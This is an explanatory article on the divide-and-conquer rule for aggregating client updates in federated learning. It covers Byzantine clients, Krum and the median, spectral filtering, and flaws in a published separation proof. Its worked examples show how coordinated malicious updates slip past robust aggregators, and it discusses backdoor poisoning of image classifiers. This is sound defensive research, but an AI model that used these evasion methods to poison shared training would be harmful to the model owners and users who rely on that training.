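# Divide-and-conquer aggregation in federated learning: filtering Byzantine clients by their projection on a principal direction

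## Federated learning, Byzantine clients and robust averaging

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. Each participant, or client, such as a phone or a hospital, computes a proposed change to the model from its own data, and a central server combines the proposals without seeing the data. *Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) introduced divide-and-conquer (DnC), a procedure for combining the proposals when some clients are hostile. The server finds the direction in which the proposals differ most, discards those that lie furthest out along it, and averages the rest.

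### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. The server sends the current model, a list of d numbers, to the clients. Each client uses its own data to compute an update, also a list of d numbers, and sends it back. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) describes the two usual kinds of update. In FedSGD, the update is a gradient, which gives the slope of the model's error with respect to each parameter. In FedAvg, the client trains the model for several steps and sends the difference between the result and the model it received. The server combines the n updates into one using an aggregation rule, ordinarily the average, and adjusts the model with it. For neural networks, d is commonly around a million and can be far larger.

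*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two settings. In cross-silo learning, the clients are typically 2 to 100 organisations or data centres, which are almost always available and can all take part in every round. In cross-device learning, there may be as many as ten billion clients, such as phones or sensors, and the server picks perhaps 50 to 5,000 of them for a round. Most devices take part in a given task only once, so the server cannot build up a record of which ones have behaved well.

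Sampling also makes the number of malicious clients vary randomly between rounds. In one experiment, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr drew 10 clients per round from a pool of 50, of which 10 were malicious. About 8% of such draws contain no malicious clients, while in about 1.8% at least half the clients are malicious, or about 22 rounds in a run of 1,200. Li and colleagues had every client take part in every round of their experiments because random selection can break the assumption of an honest majority.

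### Byzantine clients and what they know

If a server takes the plain average of its clients' updates, a single malicious client can control the result. Suppose four honest clients propose 1, 2, 2 and 3 for some parameter, so that their mean is 2, and an attacker who controls a fifth client wants the average to be −10. The honest values sum to 8, so the fifth client sends 5 × (−10) − 8 = −58, and the five numbers now average −10. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that a single client can force any output vector if the server uses a weighted sum with non-zero weights. The attacker needs to know the sum of the other updates to choose the output exactly, but can still ruin the model without it by sending an enormous update.

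A Byzantine client may send any update. The term comes from a 1982 paper on distributed computing, "The Byzantine Generals Problem", and covers malfunction as well as malice. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) specify that Byzantine machines may know the whole system, including the learning algorithm, and may collude.

An untargeted attack by malicious clients lowers the model's accuracy on every kind of input, while a targeted attack causes errors only on chosen inputs. Backdoor attacks, which make the model misbehave when an input contains a planted trigger, are targeted. In *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026) distinguish targeted and untargeted attacks from attacks that extract private information. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed DnC against untargeted attacks in which malicious clients write their updates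 directly instead of tampering with training data.

They also sorted attackers by two kinds of knowledge.

| Name in the 2021 paper | Knows the honest clients' updates | Knows the aggregation rule |
|---|---|---|
| agr-updates | yes | yes |
| agr-only | no | yes |
| updates-only | yes | no |
| agnostic | no | no |

All four attackers see the global model in each round and control fewer than half of the clients, since no rule can help once the attackers are the majority. An attacker who cannot see the honest updates estimates them by running the honest computation on the malicious devices' data. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr concede that the all-knowing attacker has limited practical significance. It is still the right one to test against if the server's operator wants to know the worst case, and Raj and colleagues point out that an adversary can move from little knowledge to complete knowledge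 over the rounds.

### The older robust rules

A robust rule is meant to keep the bias small, where bias is the distance between the server's aggregate and the mean of the honest updates. The rules that preceded DnC either work coordinate by coordinate or use distances between whole updates. Below, m is the number of clients the server assumes to be Byzantine, and ε = m/n is their share of the n clients.

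The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the n values in each coordinate. The trimmed mean drops the m largest and m smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. On the five numbers above, with m = 1, the median is 2 and the trimmed mean is (1 + 2 + 2)/3 ≈ 1.67.

Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its n − m − 2 nearest neighbours. The server keeps only the update with the lowest score. In the example, each score uses two neighbours. The two 2s score 1 each, the 1 and the 3 score 2 each, and −58 scores 59² + 60² = 7,081, so Krum returns 2.

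Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates, which wastes less of the honest clients' work. In the 2017 version the server picks one update by Krum, removes it from the pool and repeats. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, analyse the simpler version that averages the lowest scorers all at once, and they supply the robustness proof that Blanchard and colleagues had left open. (Their score counts n − m − 1 neighbours, one more than the original, although they describe the two as the same. Nothing here turns on it.)

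*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) introduced Bulyan, which combines the two families. The server selects at most n − 2m updates as Multi-Krum does, then takes their trimmed mean. Bulyan's guarantee requires n ≥ 4m + 3, so the Byzantine share must stay below a quarter, and five clients are too few even for m = 1.

### Why small shifts add up

Krum, Multi-Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all handle −58 easily. Subtler damage is harder to stop. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with three honest values, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, whose mean is 0.1, and two Byzantine values, −4 and −2. The median of the five is −0.1, which has the opposite sign from the honest mean, even though it lies inside the honest range, as it must when honest clients are the majority.

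In one coordinate that is an error of 0.2. But the length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, so an error of δ in each of d coordinates has length δ√d. If we repeat the example in a million coordinates, shuffling the honest values among the honest clients each time, the bias has length 0.2 × 1,000 = 200. The honest mean has length 100, and the aggregate has the same length but points in the opposite direction.

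This is consistent with theory. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, note that an attacker can shift each coordinate by an amount proportional to √ε, which gives the median and the trimmed mean a worst-case bias of order √(εd). *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) gives the same rate, compared with a best possible √ε, when the only assumption is a limit on how much honest updates vary in any direction. For normally distributed data, Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, give ε√d, compared with a best possible ε. In both cases the rate is √d times the best possible, which is a factor of 1,000 for a million parameters.

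Yin and colleagues acknowledged that their error rates might not scale optimally with the dimension d. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) still uses both coordinate-wise rules, as simple, fast methods that work well when d is small.

Distance-based rules have the same trouble for a related reason. A single distance summarises a million coordinates, and honest noise alone makes that distance large. For example, if n = 50, m = 10 and d = 1,000,000, and the honest values in each coordinate scatter independently around their mean with standard deviation 0.01, then each honest update lies about 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 from the honest mean, and two honest updates lie about √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14.1 apart. If all ten malicious clients send the honest mean plus the same offset of length 10, their updates are also about 14.1 from every honest one, so none is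 unusually far away, and they are at distance zero from each other. Each Krum score is the sum of 38 squared distances. A malicious update scores 9 × 0 + 29 × 200 = 5,800 and an honest one scores 38 × 200 = 7,600, so Krum selects a malicious update.

The coordinate-wise rules do no better if the attackers spread the offset evenly. The offset is then 0.01 per coordinate, or one standard deviation, and about a sixth of honest clients' values lie further out on the same side. The table shows how far the aggregate shifts along the offset. The figures for the trimmed mean and the median are for normally distributed honest values.

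| Rule | Shift along the attackers' offset |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.0 |
| Multi-Krum, averaging 40 updates | 2.5 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping 10 values at each end | about 3.1 |
| Median | about 3.2 |
| Krum | 10 |

Every robust rule in the table does worse than the average it was meant to replace. Bulyan would also do worse, because its first stage selects malicious updates over honest ones for the same reason Krum does. This raises the malicious share from a fifth to about a third before trimming begins.

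The published guarantees are consistent with this. Blanchard and colleagues' result for Krum holds only if the true gradient is longer than η√d·σ, where σ is the standard deviation per coordinate and η depends on n and m. For 50 clients with 10 Byzantine, η is about 19.6, so the gradient would have to be longer than 196, roughly twenty times the noise in a single honest update. Bareilles and colleagues' bound for Multi-Krum does not include d, but it limits squared error relative to the honest updates' variance summed over all coordinates. Here that sum is 100, and the bound permits a bias of about 21.

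### Variance along a direction

The ten malicious updates look normal in every coordinate and in their distances to honest updates, but they stand out along the direction of their shared offset. Honest updates have a standard deviation of 0.01 along that direction, while the malicious ones are 10 away from the honest mean, or a thousand standard deviations. But the server does not know which direction to check.

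Updates with only two coordinates can be plotted as dots on a plane. If we draw a straight line through the mean of the dots and drop each dot perpendicularly onto it, the dot's position on the line, measured from the mean, is its projection. The average of the squared projections is the variance along that direction. The principal direction is the one with the largest variance. For an oval cloud of dots, it is the long axis.

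Suppose four honest clients send (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2), with mean (0, 0), and a fifth, malicious client sends (2, 2). Each of its coordinates matches a value sent by an honest client. The mean of all five updates is (0.4, 0.4). Their variance is 2.24 along either axis, 1.6 along the falling diagonal and 2.88 along the rising diagonal, which is the maximum. Measured from the mean, the malicious update has a squared projection of 5.12 on the rising diagonal, compared with 3.92 for (−2, 0) and (0, −2) and 0.72 for the other two. The gap is small because shifting both coordinates by the same amount moves an update only √2 times as far as shifting one, whereas with d coordinates the factor is √d.

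The d × d covariance matrix Σ determines the variance along every direction. The entry in row j and column k is the average product of coordinates j and k after subtracting the mean, so the diagonal contains the variance of each coordinate. In the example, both diagonal entries are 2.24 and both off-diagonal entries are 0.64. The variance along a unit vector v is vᵀΣv, which is 2.24 + 0.64 = 2.88 along the rising diagonal and 2.24 − 0.64 = 1.6 along the falling one. The principal direction is the eigenvector of Σ with the largest eigenvalue, and that eigenvalue is the variance along it. The median and the trimmed mean treat each coordinate separately, so they ignore the off-diagonal entries, where coordinated pushing shows up.

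For a given fraction of malicious updates, the further they shift the average, the more variance they add. If a fraction ε of the updates is malicious and their average lies at distance L from the honest mean, the plain average moves by Δ = εL in the direction of the malicious average. The gap between the two groups adds ε(1 − ε)L² = (1 − ε)Δ²/ε to the variance along that direction. In the example of the fifty clients, where ε = 0.2 and Δ = 2, this is 16.

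With fifty updates in a million dimensions, chance alone produces directions with a variance of about 100/50 = 2, but the variance of 16 along the attack direction is well above that. The total variance drops from 100 to 96 because the malicious updates are identical, so a server that monitored only total variance would not detect the attack.

If no direction has variance above V, a fraction ε of malicious updates cannot have moved the average by more than √(εV/(1 − ε)), a bound that does not depend on the dimension d. The Tukey median, long known to statisticians, achieves robustness by considering every direction, but computing it is NP-hard and impractical for large d. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) introduced a filter that uses the direction of largest variance to decide which points to remove. Diakonikolas and Kane count it among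 the first efficient methods for high-dimensional data and credit it with the first dimension-independent error bounds achievable in polynomial time. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr cite spectral methods of this family, so they overgeneralize when they say that the error bounds of all the robust rules they cite depend on dimension.

DnC applies this idea to federated learning. It rests on the premise that a malicious update has impact "if and only if" it deviates significantly from the honest ones along some direction. The calculation supports part of this, since a group that moves the average must add variance along the direction of the move. But that direction need not be the principal one, because honest updates may vary more along another, and the malicious updates need not have the largest projections. If a second malicious client in the two-dimensional example also sends (2, 2), the rising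 diagonal is still the principal direction, but the overall mean moves to (0.67, 0.67). The squared projections are then 3.56 for each malicious update and 5.56 for each of the honest updates (−2, 0) and (0, −2). A server that discarded the two updates with the largest squared projections would remove two honest clients and keep both malicious ones. The resulting average, (1.5, 1.5), is more than twice as far from the honest mean as the average of all the updates.

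## How divide-and-conquer works, step by step

The basic filter discards the updates that lie furthest out along their principal direction. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr have the server compute this direction from a random sample of coordinates, because they considered it too much computation for updates with a million coordinates. They also let the server repeat the procedure with fresh samples and keep only the clients that are never filtered out.

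### The algorithm

The server starts with n updates x₁, …, xₙ, each a list of d numbers. It also needs four settings: the number m of clients it assumes are Byzantine, the filtering fraction c, the number b of coordinates to sample, and the number of passes (niters in the paper). Each pass has six steps.

1. Draw a random set r of b coordinates out of the d.
2. Cut every update down to those coordinates, and call the shortened update zᵢ. If d = 5 and r contains the first and fourth coordinates, zᵢ consists of the first and fourth entries of xᵢ.
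3. Compute the mean µ = (1/n) Σ zᵢ and subtract it from each zᵢ. The centred updates zᵢ − µ are the rows of an n × b matrix Z.
4. Find the top right singular vector of Z, which is the unit vector v that makes the length of Zv as large as possible.
5. Give each client the outlier score sᵢ = ((zᵢ − µ) · v)².
6. Keep the n − c·m clients with the lowest scores.

After the last pass, the server finds the clients that appear in every kept set, I = I₁ ∩ I₂ ∩ …, and averages their updates in all d coordinates. The aggregate is (1/|I|) Σ xᵢ, summed over the clients in I.

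The vector v is the principal direction of the shortened updates because it is the top eigenvector of their covariance matrix, ZᵀZ/n. The n scores add up to n times the variance along v, which is the largest variance along any direction. A client's score is therefore its contribution to this variance, and DnC removes the clients that contribute the most.

Line 9 of the printed algorithm contains a slip. It computes the score from ∇ᵢ − µ, where ∇ᵢ is the paper's symbol for the full update. That vector has d entries, while µ and v have only b, so the subtraction makes no sense unless b = d. The formula must mean the shortened update, as in step 5, and the accompanying text does describe projections of the centred, subsampled gradients. One could also repair the line by using the full mean and filling v with zeros outside the sample, which gives the same scores. Shejwalkar (2023), in *Quantifying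 and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning*, reprints the line unchanged. (The printed loop also never sets its counter i to zero, and it uses the same letter to number the clients.)

### A round with five clients

Suppose four honest clients and one malicious client each send an update with two coordinates. The server uses both coordinates, makes one pass, and sets m = 1 and c = 1.

| Client | Update | Projection on v | Outlier score |
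|---|---|---|---|
| 1, honest | (1.0, 0.2) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2, honest | (1.1, −0.1) | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 3, honest | (0.9, 0.0) | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 4, honest | (1.0, −0.1) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5, malicious | (−4, 0) | −4.0 | 16 |

The plain average is (0, 0), so a server that used it would leave the model unchanged, and training would stall. Centring also changes nothing, so the rows of Z are the updates themselves. ZᵀZ has 20.02 and 0.06 on its diagonal and −0.01 off it. Its top eigenvector is about (1, −0.0005), almost exactly the horizontal axis. The variance along it is 20.02/5 ≈ 4.0, compared with about 0.01 in the perpendicular direction.

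The server discards client 5 and averages the other four updates, which gives (1.0, 0.0), the honest mean. This attacker is easy to defend against, since the coordinate-wise median also returns (1.0, 0.0) and Krum returns client 4's update, (1.0, −0.1).

### Why the scores and removals take this form

If v is a top singular vector then so is −v, and numerical software may return either. With v pointing right, the malicious client's projection is −4 and the honest ones are about 1, so a server that discarded the largest signed number would remove client 2. It would remove the attacker only if v pointed left. Squaring the projections gives the same scores for v and −v, and lets the filter catch attackers at both ends of the line. Absolute values would produce the same ranking, but they would not add up to the variance.

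The mean in step 3 includes the malicious updates, so attackers can shift the point from which the server measures distance. This does limited harm while attackers are a minority, because their updates remain farther from the overall mean than the honest mean is. If the malicious updates are at distance L from the honest mean, they pull the overall mean εL towards them. They are then (1 − ε)L from the overall mean, and the honest mean is εL from it on the other side. In the example, L = 5 and ε = 0.2, so the distances are 4 and 1, and the squared distances are 16 and 1.

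The ratio of the squared distances is ((1 − ε)/ε)², which falls from 16 at 20% malicious clients to 5.4 at 30% and 2.25 at 40%. It reaches 1 at 50%, where the two groups are equally far from the mean on opposite sides. Scatter among the honest updates can hide the difference well below 50%. In the earlier six-client example, where two clients sent (2, 2), the ratio was 4, but two honest clients still had higher scores than the attackers.

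DnC removes whole clients, whereas the trimmed mean removes individual values. On the five updates above, the trimmed mean drops −4 and 1.1 from the first coordinate, and −0.1 and 0.2 from the second, which nobody is attacking. It returns about (0.97, −0.03). Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had a broader reason to remove malicious updates outright. Earlier rules came with proofs that training converges, but a neural network can converge to a bad model, and their own attacks caused networks to do so.

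Removing whole clients also makes coordinate sampling possible, because the server can evaluate a client on 10,000 coordinates and then exclude it from all one million. But if the server removes an honest client by mistake, it loses everything that client contributed.

The server always discards c·m clients per pass, even when the scores are similar. Suppose the fifth client had been honest and had sent (1.0, 0.0). The principal direction would be nearly vertical, client 1 would have the highest score because its second coordinate is 0.2, and the server would return (1.0, −0.05) instead of (1.0, 0.0), the mean of all five. The error is small here because the honest clients agree closely.

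### Repeated passes

In the five-client example, the server needs repeated passes because a single pass can miss the attacker. Suppose it samples one coordinate per pass (b = 1). If it draws the first coordinate, it discards client 5, as before. If it draws the second, it has only the values 0.2, −0.1, 0, −0.1 and 0, so it discards client 1 and keeps client 5, the attacker. If that were the only pass, the aggregate would be (−0.25, −0.05), and the model would move backwards. If the server makes both passes and intersects the kept sets, clients 2, 3 and 4 remain, and their average is about (1.0, −0.07).

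A client, whether honest or an attacker, remains in the average only if it survives every pass. With n = 50, m = 10 and c = 1, five passes can leave anywhere from 40 clients, if each pass discards the same ten, to none, if each discards a different ten. The printed algorithm has no step for handling an empty intersection. If the passes discarded clients independently at random, about 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% would survive, or 16 of the 50. In practice, the discarded groups overlap more than that when the same clients stand out in many coordinates.

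All passes start from the full set of n updates and differ only in the coordinates they draw, so with b = d they would be identical. Choudhary and colleagues stress that DnC never recomputes the direction after removing clients. This distinguishes it from the iterative filters in robust statistics, despite the parameter name niters.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr used a single pass in every DnC experiment whose settings they report, so the intersection had no effect on those results. They set b = 10,000, which is 1% of the coordinates for a model with a million parameters. For their three IID datasets (MNIST, CIFAR10 and Purchase), they set c = 1, so the server discarded exactly as many clients as it assumed to be malicious.

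For FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters with heterogeneous clients, they set c = (n − 1)/n. This choice is puzzling because it can make the number of clients to discard a fraction, and the algorithm has no rounding rule. Shejwalkar gives 60 clients per round for this dataset, with 20% malicious, so m would be 12 and c·m would be 11.8. Rounding to the nearest whole number gives 12, the same as c = 1, while rounding down gives 11 and guarantees that at least one of the 12 malicious clients stays in.

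### Origins in centralized training

The outlier score comes from work on centralized training, where one party holds all the data but an attacker may have tampered with some of it. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) used it in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* to find training images that an attacker had marked with a small pattern and mislabelled as a chosen class.

Their method first trains a network on the whole suspect dataset. Then, for each class, it records every image's learned representation (the image's activations in a late layer of the network). It centres these vectors, finds their top right singular vector and squares their projections onto it, as in steps 3 to 5. It removes the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as are assumed to be poisoned, and trains a new network on the rest.

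In one test on CIFAR10, the attacker added 250 poisoned images to the 5,000 in the class "bird", and the network classified 74.2% of marked test images as birds. The filter missed 57 of the 250, but the retrained network misclassified only 2.0% of marked images this way, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. Most other runs left ten or fewer poisoned images. In another test, poisoning the class "cat" raised the largest singular value from about 1,017 to 1,884 but the next largest only from 892 to 1,031, so most of the added variance lay along one direction.

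Tran and colleagues also found that the filter failed on raw pixels, because clean images vary too much. The lengths of the learned representations did not separate the two groups well either. Distance-based rules such as Krum have the same weakness.

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) applied the same score to gradients. It trains a model on all the data and computes each data point's gradient at the trained model. It then scores the centred gradients, removes some of the points with the highest scores, retrains, and repeats. As with client updates, outliers that pull the model away add variance along a common direction.

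The version of Sever with a proof uses the scores and a random cut-off to determine how many points to remove. If the scores add up to less than a threshold based on the variance of clean gradients, it stops. Otherwise it draws a random cut-off between zero and the highest score and removes every point whose score is at or above it, so a point's chance of removal is its score divided by the highest score. On the five updates above, one draw would always remove the malicious client, and about 92% of the time it would remove no other clients.

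In their experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues used a simpler version that removes a fixed fraction of points in each of a fixed number of rounds. With 3% outliers in a spam-classification dataset, two rounds kept the test error at or below 7% against 42 of 48 attacks, but the worst of the other six raised it to 13.5%. Some outliers had zero gradient at first because the model classified them correctly, and the filter could detect them only after it had removed others and the model had changed. A third round reduced the error to at most 7.4% for all six.

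| | Spectral signatures | Sever | DnC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors scored | Learned representations of training images | Gradients of training points | Sampled coordinates of client updates |
| Number removed | 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned images | Set by a random cut-off, or a fixed fraction per round | c·m clients per pass |
| Direction recomputed after removal | No | Yes | No |
| Duration of removal | Permanent | Permanent | One training round |

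Shejwalkar and Houmansadr credit both Sever and spectral signatures. Clients send gradients in their experiments, so DnC scores gradients as Sever does, and it shares Sever's aim of preventing general damage to the model. Like spectral signatures, it removes a preset number of suspects without rescoring the rest. The condition under which the filter should separate malicious from benign clients also comes from Tran and colleagues. DnC adds coordinate sampling and the intersection of several passes.

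Sever's success does not guarantee that DnC will work, because DnC leaves out the repeated filtering that made Sever succeed in those six cases. Each new training round brings gradients from an updated model, but the clients that DnC discarded also return. DnC is closer to an earlier design that Diakonikolas and colleagues considered, which robustly estimates the average gradient at every training step. They preferred to filter only after training had converged, partly because a filtering step takes more computation than a gradient step. A federated server that averages updates every round has to filter every round, so it matters more that filtering takes little computation.

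The success of spectral signatures against backdoors does not transfer to DnC either. Tran and colleagues, who cite Sever among other robust optimization methods, tried several such methods on their backdoored data. They report, without giving figures, that the methods could not reliably detect the poisoned images. Like Sever, DnC scores gradients, and its designers tested it only against untargeted attacks.

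### Public implementations

Choudhary and colleagues report that the 2021 paper's original artefacts did not include an implementation of DnC, although Shejwalkar's GitHub profile lists a repository named NDSS21-Model-Poisoning as the paper's code. They wrote their own implementation and checked it in private correspondence with one of the paper's two authors. Anyone implementing DnC from the printed algorithm alone has to correct line 9 and choose a rounding rule for c·m.

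Blades, a Python framework for benchmarking robust federated learning, includes an implementation of divide-and-conquer (DnC). By default, the DnC class in Blades' *Source code for fedlib.aggregators.aggregators* samples 10,000 coordinates and sets c = 1, as in the paper's IID experiments, but it makes five passes instead of the paper's one. If the code intersects the kept sets as the algorithm requires, five passes discard at least as many clients as a single pass, and possibly several times more. A benchmark therefore tests a different rule from the one behind the 2021 results unless the user sets the number of passes to one.

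How a program combines the kept sets from several passes is also worth checking. A union would retain every client that survived at least one pass, so extra passes would weaken the filter. The five-client example can be used as a test. With one pass on each coordinate, an intersection gives (1.0, −0.07), while a union keeps all five clients and returns the stalled average, (0, 0).

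## What the separation guarantee says and assumes

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr support DnC with a lemma from Tran and colleagues' work on backdoors. The lemma gives how far apart the means of the honest and malicious updates must be for the principal direction to separate the two groups.

### Spectral separability

The definition treats each group as a probability distribution. Honest updates follow a distribution B and malicious ones a distribution M, so a random update follows the mixture U = (1 − ε)B + εM. Let µ be the mean of U and v its principal direction. B and M are ε-spectrally separable if there is a cut-off t such that

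Pr[|(X − µ) · v| > t] < ε for an honest update X, and

Pr[|(X − µ) · v| < t] < ε for a malicious update X.

The quantity |(X − µ) · v| is the square root of the outlier score. With 40 honest and 10 malicious clients, ε is 0.2, so on average the cut-off puts fewer than 8 honest and fewer than 2 malicious clients on the wrong side.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr infer that discarding the fraction ε of updates with the largest projections removes the malicious ones. Separability alone does not guarantee this, because DnC discards a fixed number of updates instead of using the cut-off t, and honest updates beyond t can rank above malicious ones. Suppose each update is a single number, and five honest clients send −2, 35 send 0, and ten malicious clients send 1. The overall mean is 0. With t = 0.5, 12.5% of the honest clients and none of the malicious ones are on the wrong side of the cut-off, so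 the groups are separable. But with c = 1, DnC discards all five honest updates of −2 and only five of the malicious updates, and returns 0.125. The honest mean is −0.25, so filtering increases the bias from 0.25 to 0.375. The group means are only 1.9 honest standard deviations apart, far less than the lemma requires.

### The lemma and its proof

Let L be the distance between the means of groups B and M, and suppose that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. Lemma 1 states that, for any ε below one half, B and M are ε-spectrally separable if L² ≥ 6σ²/ε. At ε = 0.2, this condition requires L to be at least √30 σ, or about 5.5σ.

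The dimension d does not appear in the required gap, because σ measures scatter along one direction at a time. In the earlier example with a million coordinates, σ is 0.01 and the required gap is 0.055, even though a typical honest update is at distance 10 from the honest mean.

The proof has three steps.

1. **The gap adds variance.** As before, the gap between the group means adds ε(1 − ε)L² to the variance along it, which is 4.8σ² when ε = 0.2 and L² = 30σ².
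2. **The principal direction tilts towards the gap.** Let p be the length of the gap's projection on v. Scatter within the groups adds at most σ² to the variance along v, and the gap adds ε(1 − ε)p². The total must be at least ε(1 − ε)L², since no direction has more variance than v. Hence p² ≥ L² − σ²/(ε(1 − ε)). In the numerical case, p² ≥ 30σ² − 6.25σ² = 23.75σ², so p is at least 4.9σ and v lies within about 27 degrees of the gap.
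3. **Chebyshev's inequality limits the errors.** At most a fraction σ²/s² of any distribution with variance σ² lies further than s from its mean. Setting s = σ/√ε makes this fraction ε. The cut-off needs a margin of s on each side, or 2σ/√ε in total, which is 4.5σ at ε = 0.2.

The 4.9σ from step 2 exceeds the 4.5σ from step 3, which appears to complete the proof.

### Errors in the printed proof

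Lemma 3 in the 2021 appendix gives p² ≥ 2σ²/ε, but the bound should be 4σ²/ε, because the lemma's last line starts from two thirds of L², which is two thirds of 6σ²/ε. The proof needs this larger constant. With 2 instead of 4, the final step would bound the share of malicious updates that escape by 5.8ε, which exceeds 100% at ε = 0.2.

The other error affects the result. The server measures distances from the overall mean, which along v is εp from the honest mean and (1 − ε)p from the malicious one. Both margins have to fit within the difference, (1 − 2ε)p, but Shejwalkar and Houmansadr use p instead. At ε = 0.2, the margins require 4.5σ, while the proof guarantees only 0.6 × 4.9σ ≈ 2.9σ, and even a perfectly aligned v would give only 3.3σ.

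Requiring L² ≥ 6σ²/(ε(1 − 2ε)²) repairs the proof. The table gives both thresholds and, for each, the shift εL that attackers could cause in the plain average by staying just below it.

| ε | Gap, as printed | Gap, repaired | Shift, as printed | Shift, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11.0σ | 12.2σ | 0.5σ | 0.6σ |
| 0.1 | 7.7σ | 9.7σ | 0.8σ | 1.0σ |
| 0.2 | 5.5σ | 9.1σ | 1.1σ | 1.8σ |
| 0.3 | 4.5σ | 11.2σ | 1.3σ | 3.4σ |
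| 0.4 | 3.9σ | 19.4σ | 1.5σ | 7.7σ |

The printed gap shrinks as the malicious share ε grows. This cannot be right, because squared projections no longer distinguish the groups when half the clients are malicious. The repaired gap grows without limit as ε approaches one half.

A small example shows that no corrected proof could establish the lemma's 5.5σ threshold at ε = 0.2. Suppose four honest clients send −2 and sixteen send 0.5, so that their mean is 0 and their variance is 1. Five malicious clients copy this pattern but add √30, so one sends 3.48 and four send 5.98. The overall mean is 1.10. The four honest clients at −2 are 3.10 away from it, while the malicious client at 3.48 is only 2.38 away. The definition requires both error rates to be below 20%, but any cut-off below 3.10 misclassifies at least 20% of the honest clients, and any cut-off above 2.38 misses at least 20% of the malicious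 ones. DnC still helps in this example. It discards four malicious clients and one honest client and returns 0.27, which is much closer to the honest mean than the plain average of 1.10.

Tran and colleagues' original proof has the same 2 and omits the same factor, but it has the correct minus sign in a line where the 2021 version has a plus. They call their constants "somewhat arbitrary", which is fair for the 6 but not for 1 − 2ε, which varies with ε. The omission mattered less in their setting because, with 5% of the images poisoned, including the factor raises the required gap only from 11.0σ to 12.2σ. Shejwalkar restates the lemma unchanged in 2023 and refers readers to the 2021 paper for the proof.

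Even the repaired condition is sufficient but not necessary, because Chebyshev's inequality allows for the worst possible distribution. If both groups were normally distributed with variance σ² along v, and v pointed exactly along the gap, a gap of about 2.9σ would be enough at ε = 0.2.

In Tran and colleagues' "cat" experiment, the poisoned images moved the mean representation by 7.3. If there were 500 of them among 5,500 images, as in the paper's plots, the gap between the clean and poisoned means was 11 times that, or about 81. The clean images' largest singular value of 1,017 corresponds to a standard deviation σ of 1,017/√5,000 ≈ 14.4, so the gap was about 5.6σ. At that ε, the lemma requires a gap of 8.1σ as printed and 9.9σ as repaired, yet the plotted outlier scores separate clearly.

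### Shifts too small for the guarantee

The lemma guarantees nothing when the gap is below the threshold. If ten of fifty clients are malicious and the filter catches none of them, a gap just under 5.5σ moves the plain average by √(6ε)σ, or about 1.1σ, in each round. A gap just under the repaired threshold moves it by 1.8σ.

Some error of this order is unavoidable if the only assumption about honest updates is a bound on their variance. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives a lower bound for every aggregation rule, showing that squared error is at least proportional to ε times the variance. For distributions with equal variance in every direction and tails as light as the normal distribution's, *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022) gives an error rate of ε√log(1/ε), which is much smaller than √ε when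 ε is small. The lemma does not make use of light tails, so its threshold may leave avoidable error.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr reply that malicious updates below the threshold "have no impact" on the global model's accuracy. They base this on the gaps they measured during training, since the lemma does not cover accuracy. The lemma compares the shift with the noise in honest updates, but the effect on training also depends on the honest mean. Early in training, the honest mean may be many σ long, so a shift of 1.1σ changes it little. As training converges, the mean gradient shrinks but the noise from sampling data remains. If the honest mean is 0.5σ long, a shift of 1.1σ in the opposite direction reverses the update and leaves it 0.6σ long.

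The spectral filter has failed in its original setting when the gap was small. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test of Tran and colleagues' filter on classes that each contained 100 poisoned images, which the network's features barely separated from the clean ones. The filter flagged 135 images per class, about 15% of the total. For most pairs of classes it caught no poisoned images, while a random selection of the same size would have caught about 15.

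### Whether small shifts accumulate

Honest noise largely cancels over many rounds because its direction keeps changing, but attackers can push the same way every time. In the example with 40 honest clients, the noise in their average along any one direction is σ/√40 ≈ 0.16σ per round. Over 1,200 rounds, independent noise adds up to about 5.5σ, while a constant shift of 1.1σ adds up to more than 1,300σ.

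Honest gradients change as the model moves and begin to oppose the shift, so the model does not drift that far in practice. Suppose the loss along one direction is (k/2)x², where x is the distance from the best value, so that the honest gradient is kx. A constant shift Δ moves the model until kx = Δ, where the loss is Δ²/(2k) above its minimum. Substituting Δ² = 6εσ² limits the accumulated excess loss to 3εσ²/k, which is large where the loss is nearly flat.

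Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this problem affects every rule that does not use information from earlier rounds. For each such rule, there is a loss function with curvature at least k on which the excess loss remains of order εσ²/k, however long training runs. DnC is one of these rules, because it scores each round's updates separately and would give the same result if the clients exchanged identities. The theorem requires εn ≥ 4(1 + log t) after t rounds, so with ten malicious clients it formally covers only four rounds. Covering 1,200 rounds at ε = 0.2 would require about 160 clients.

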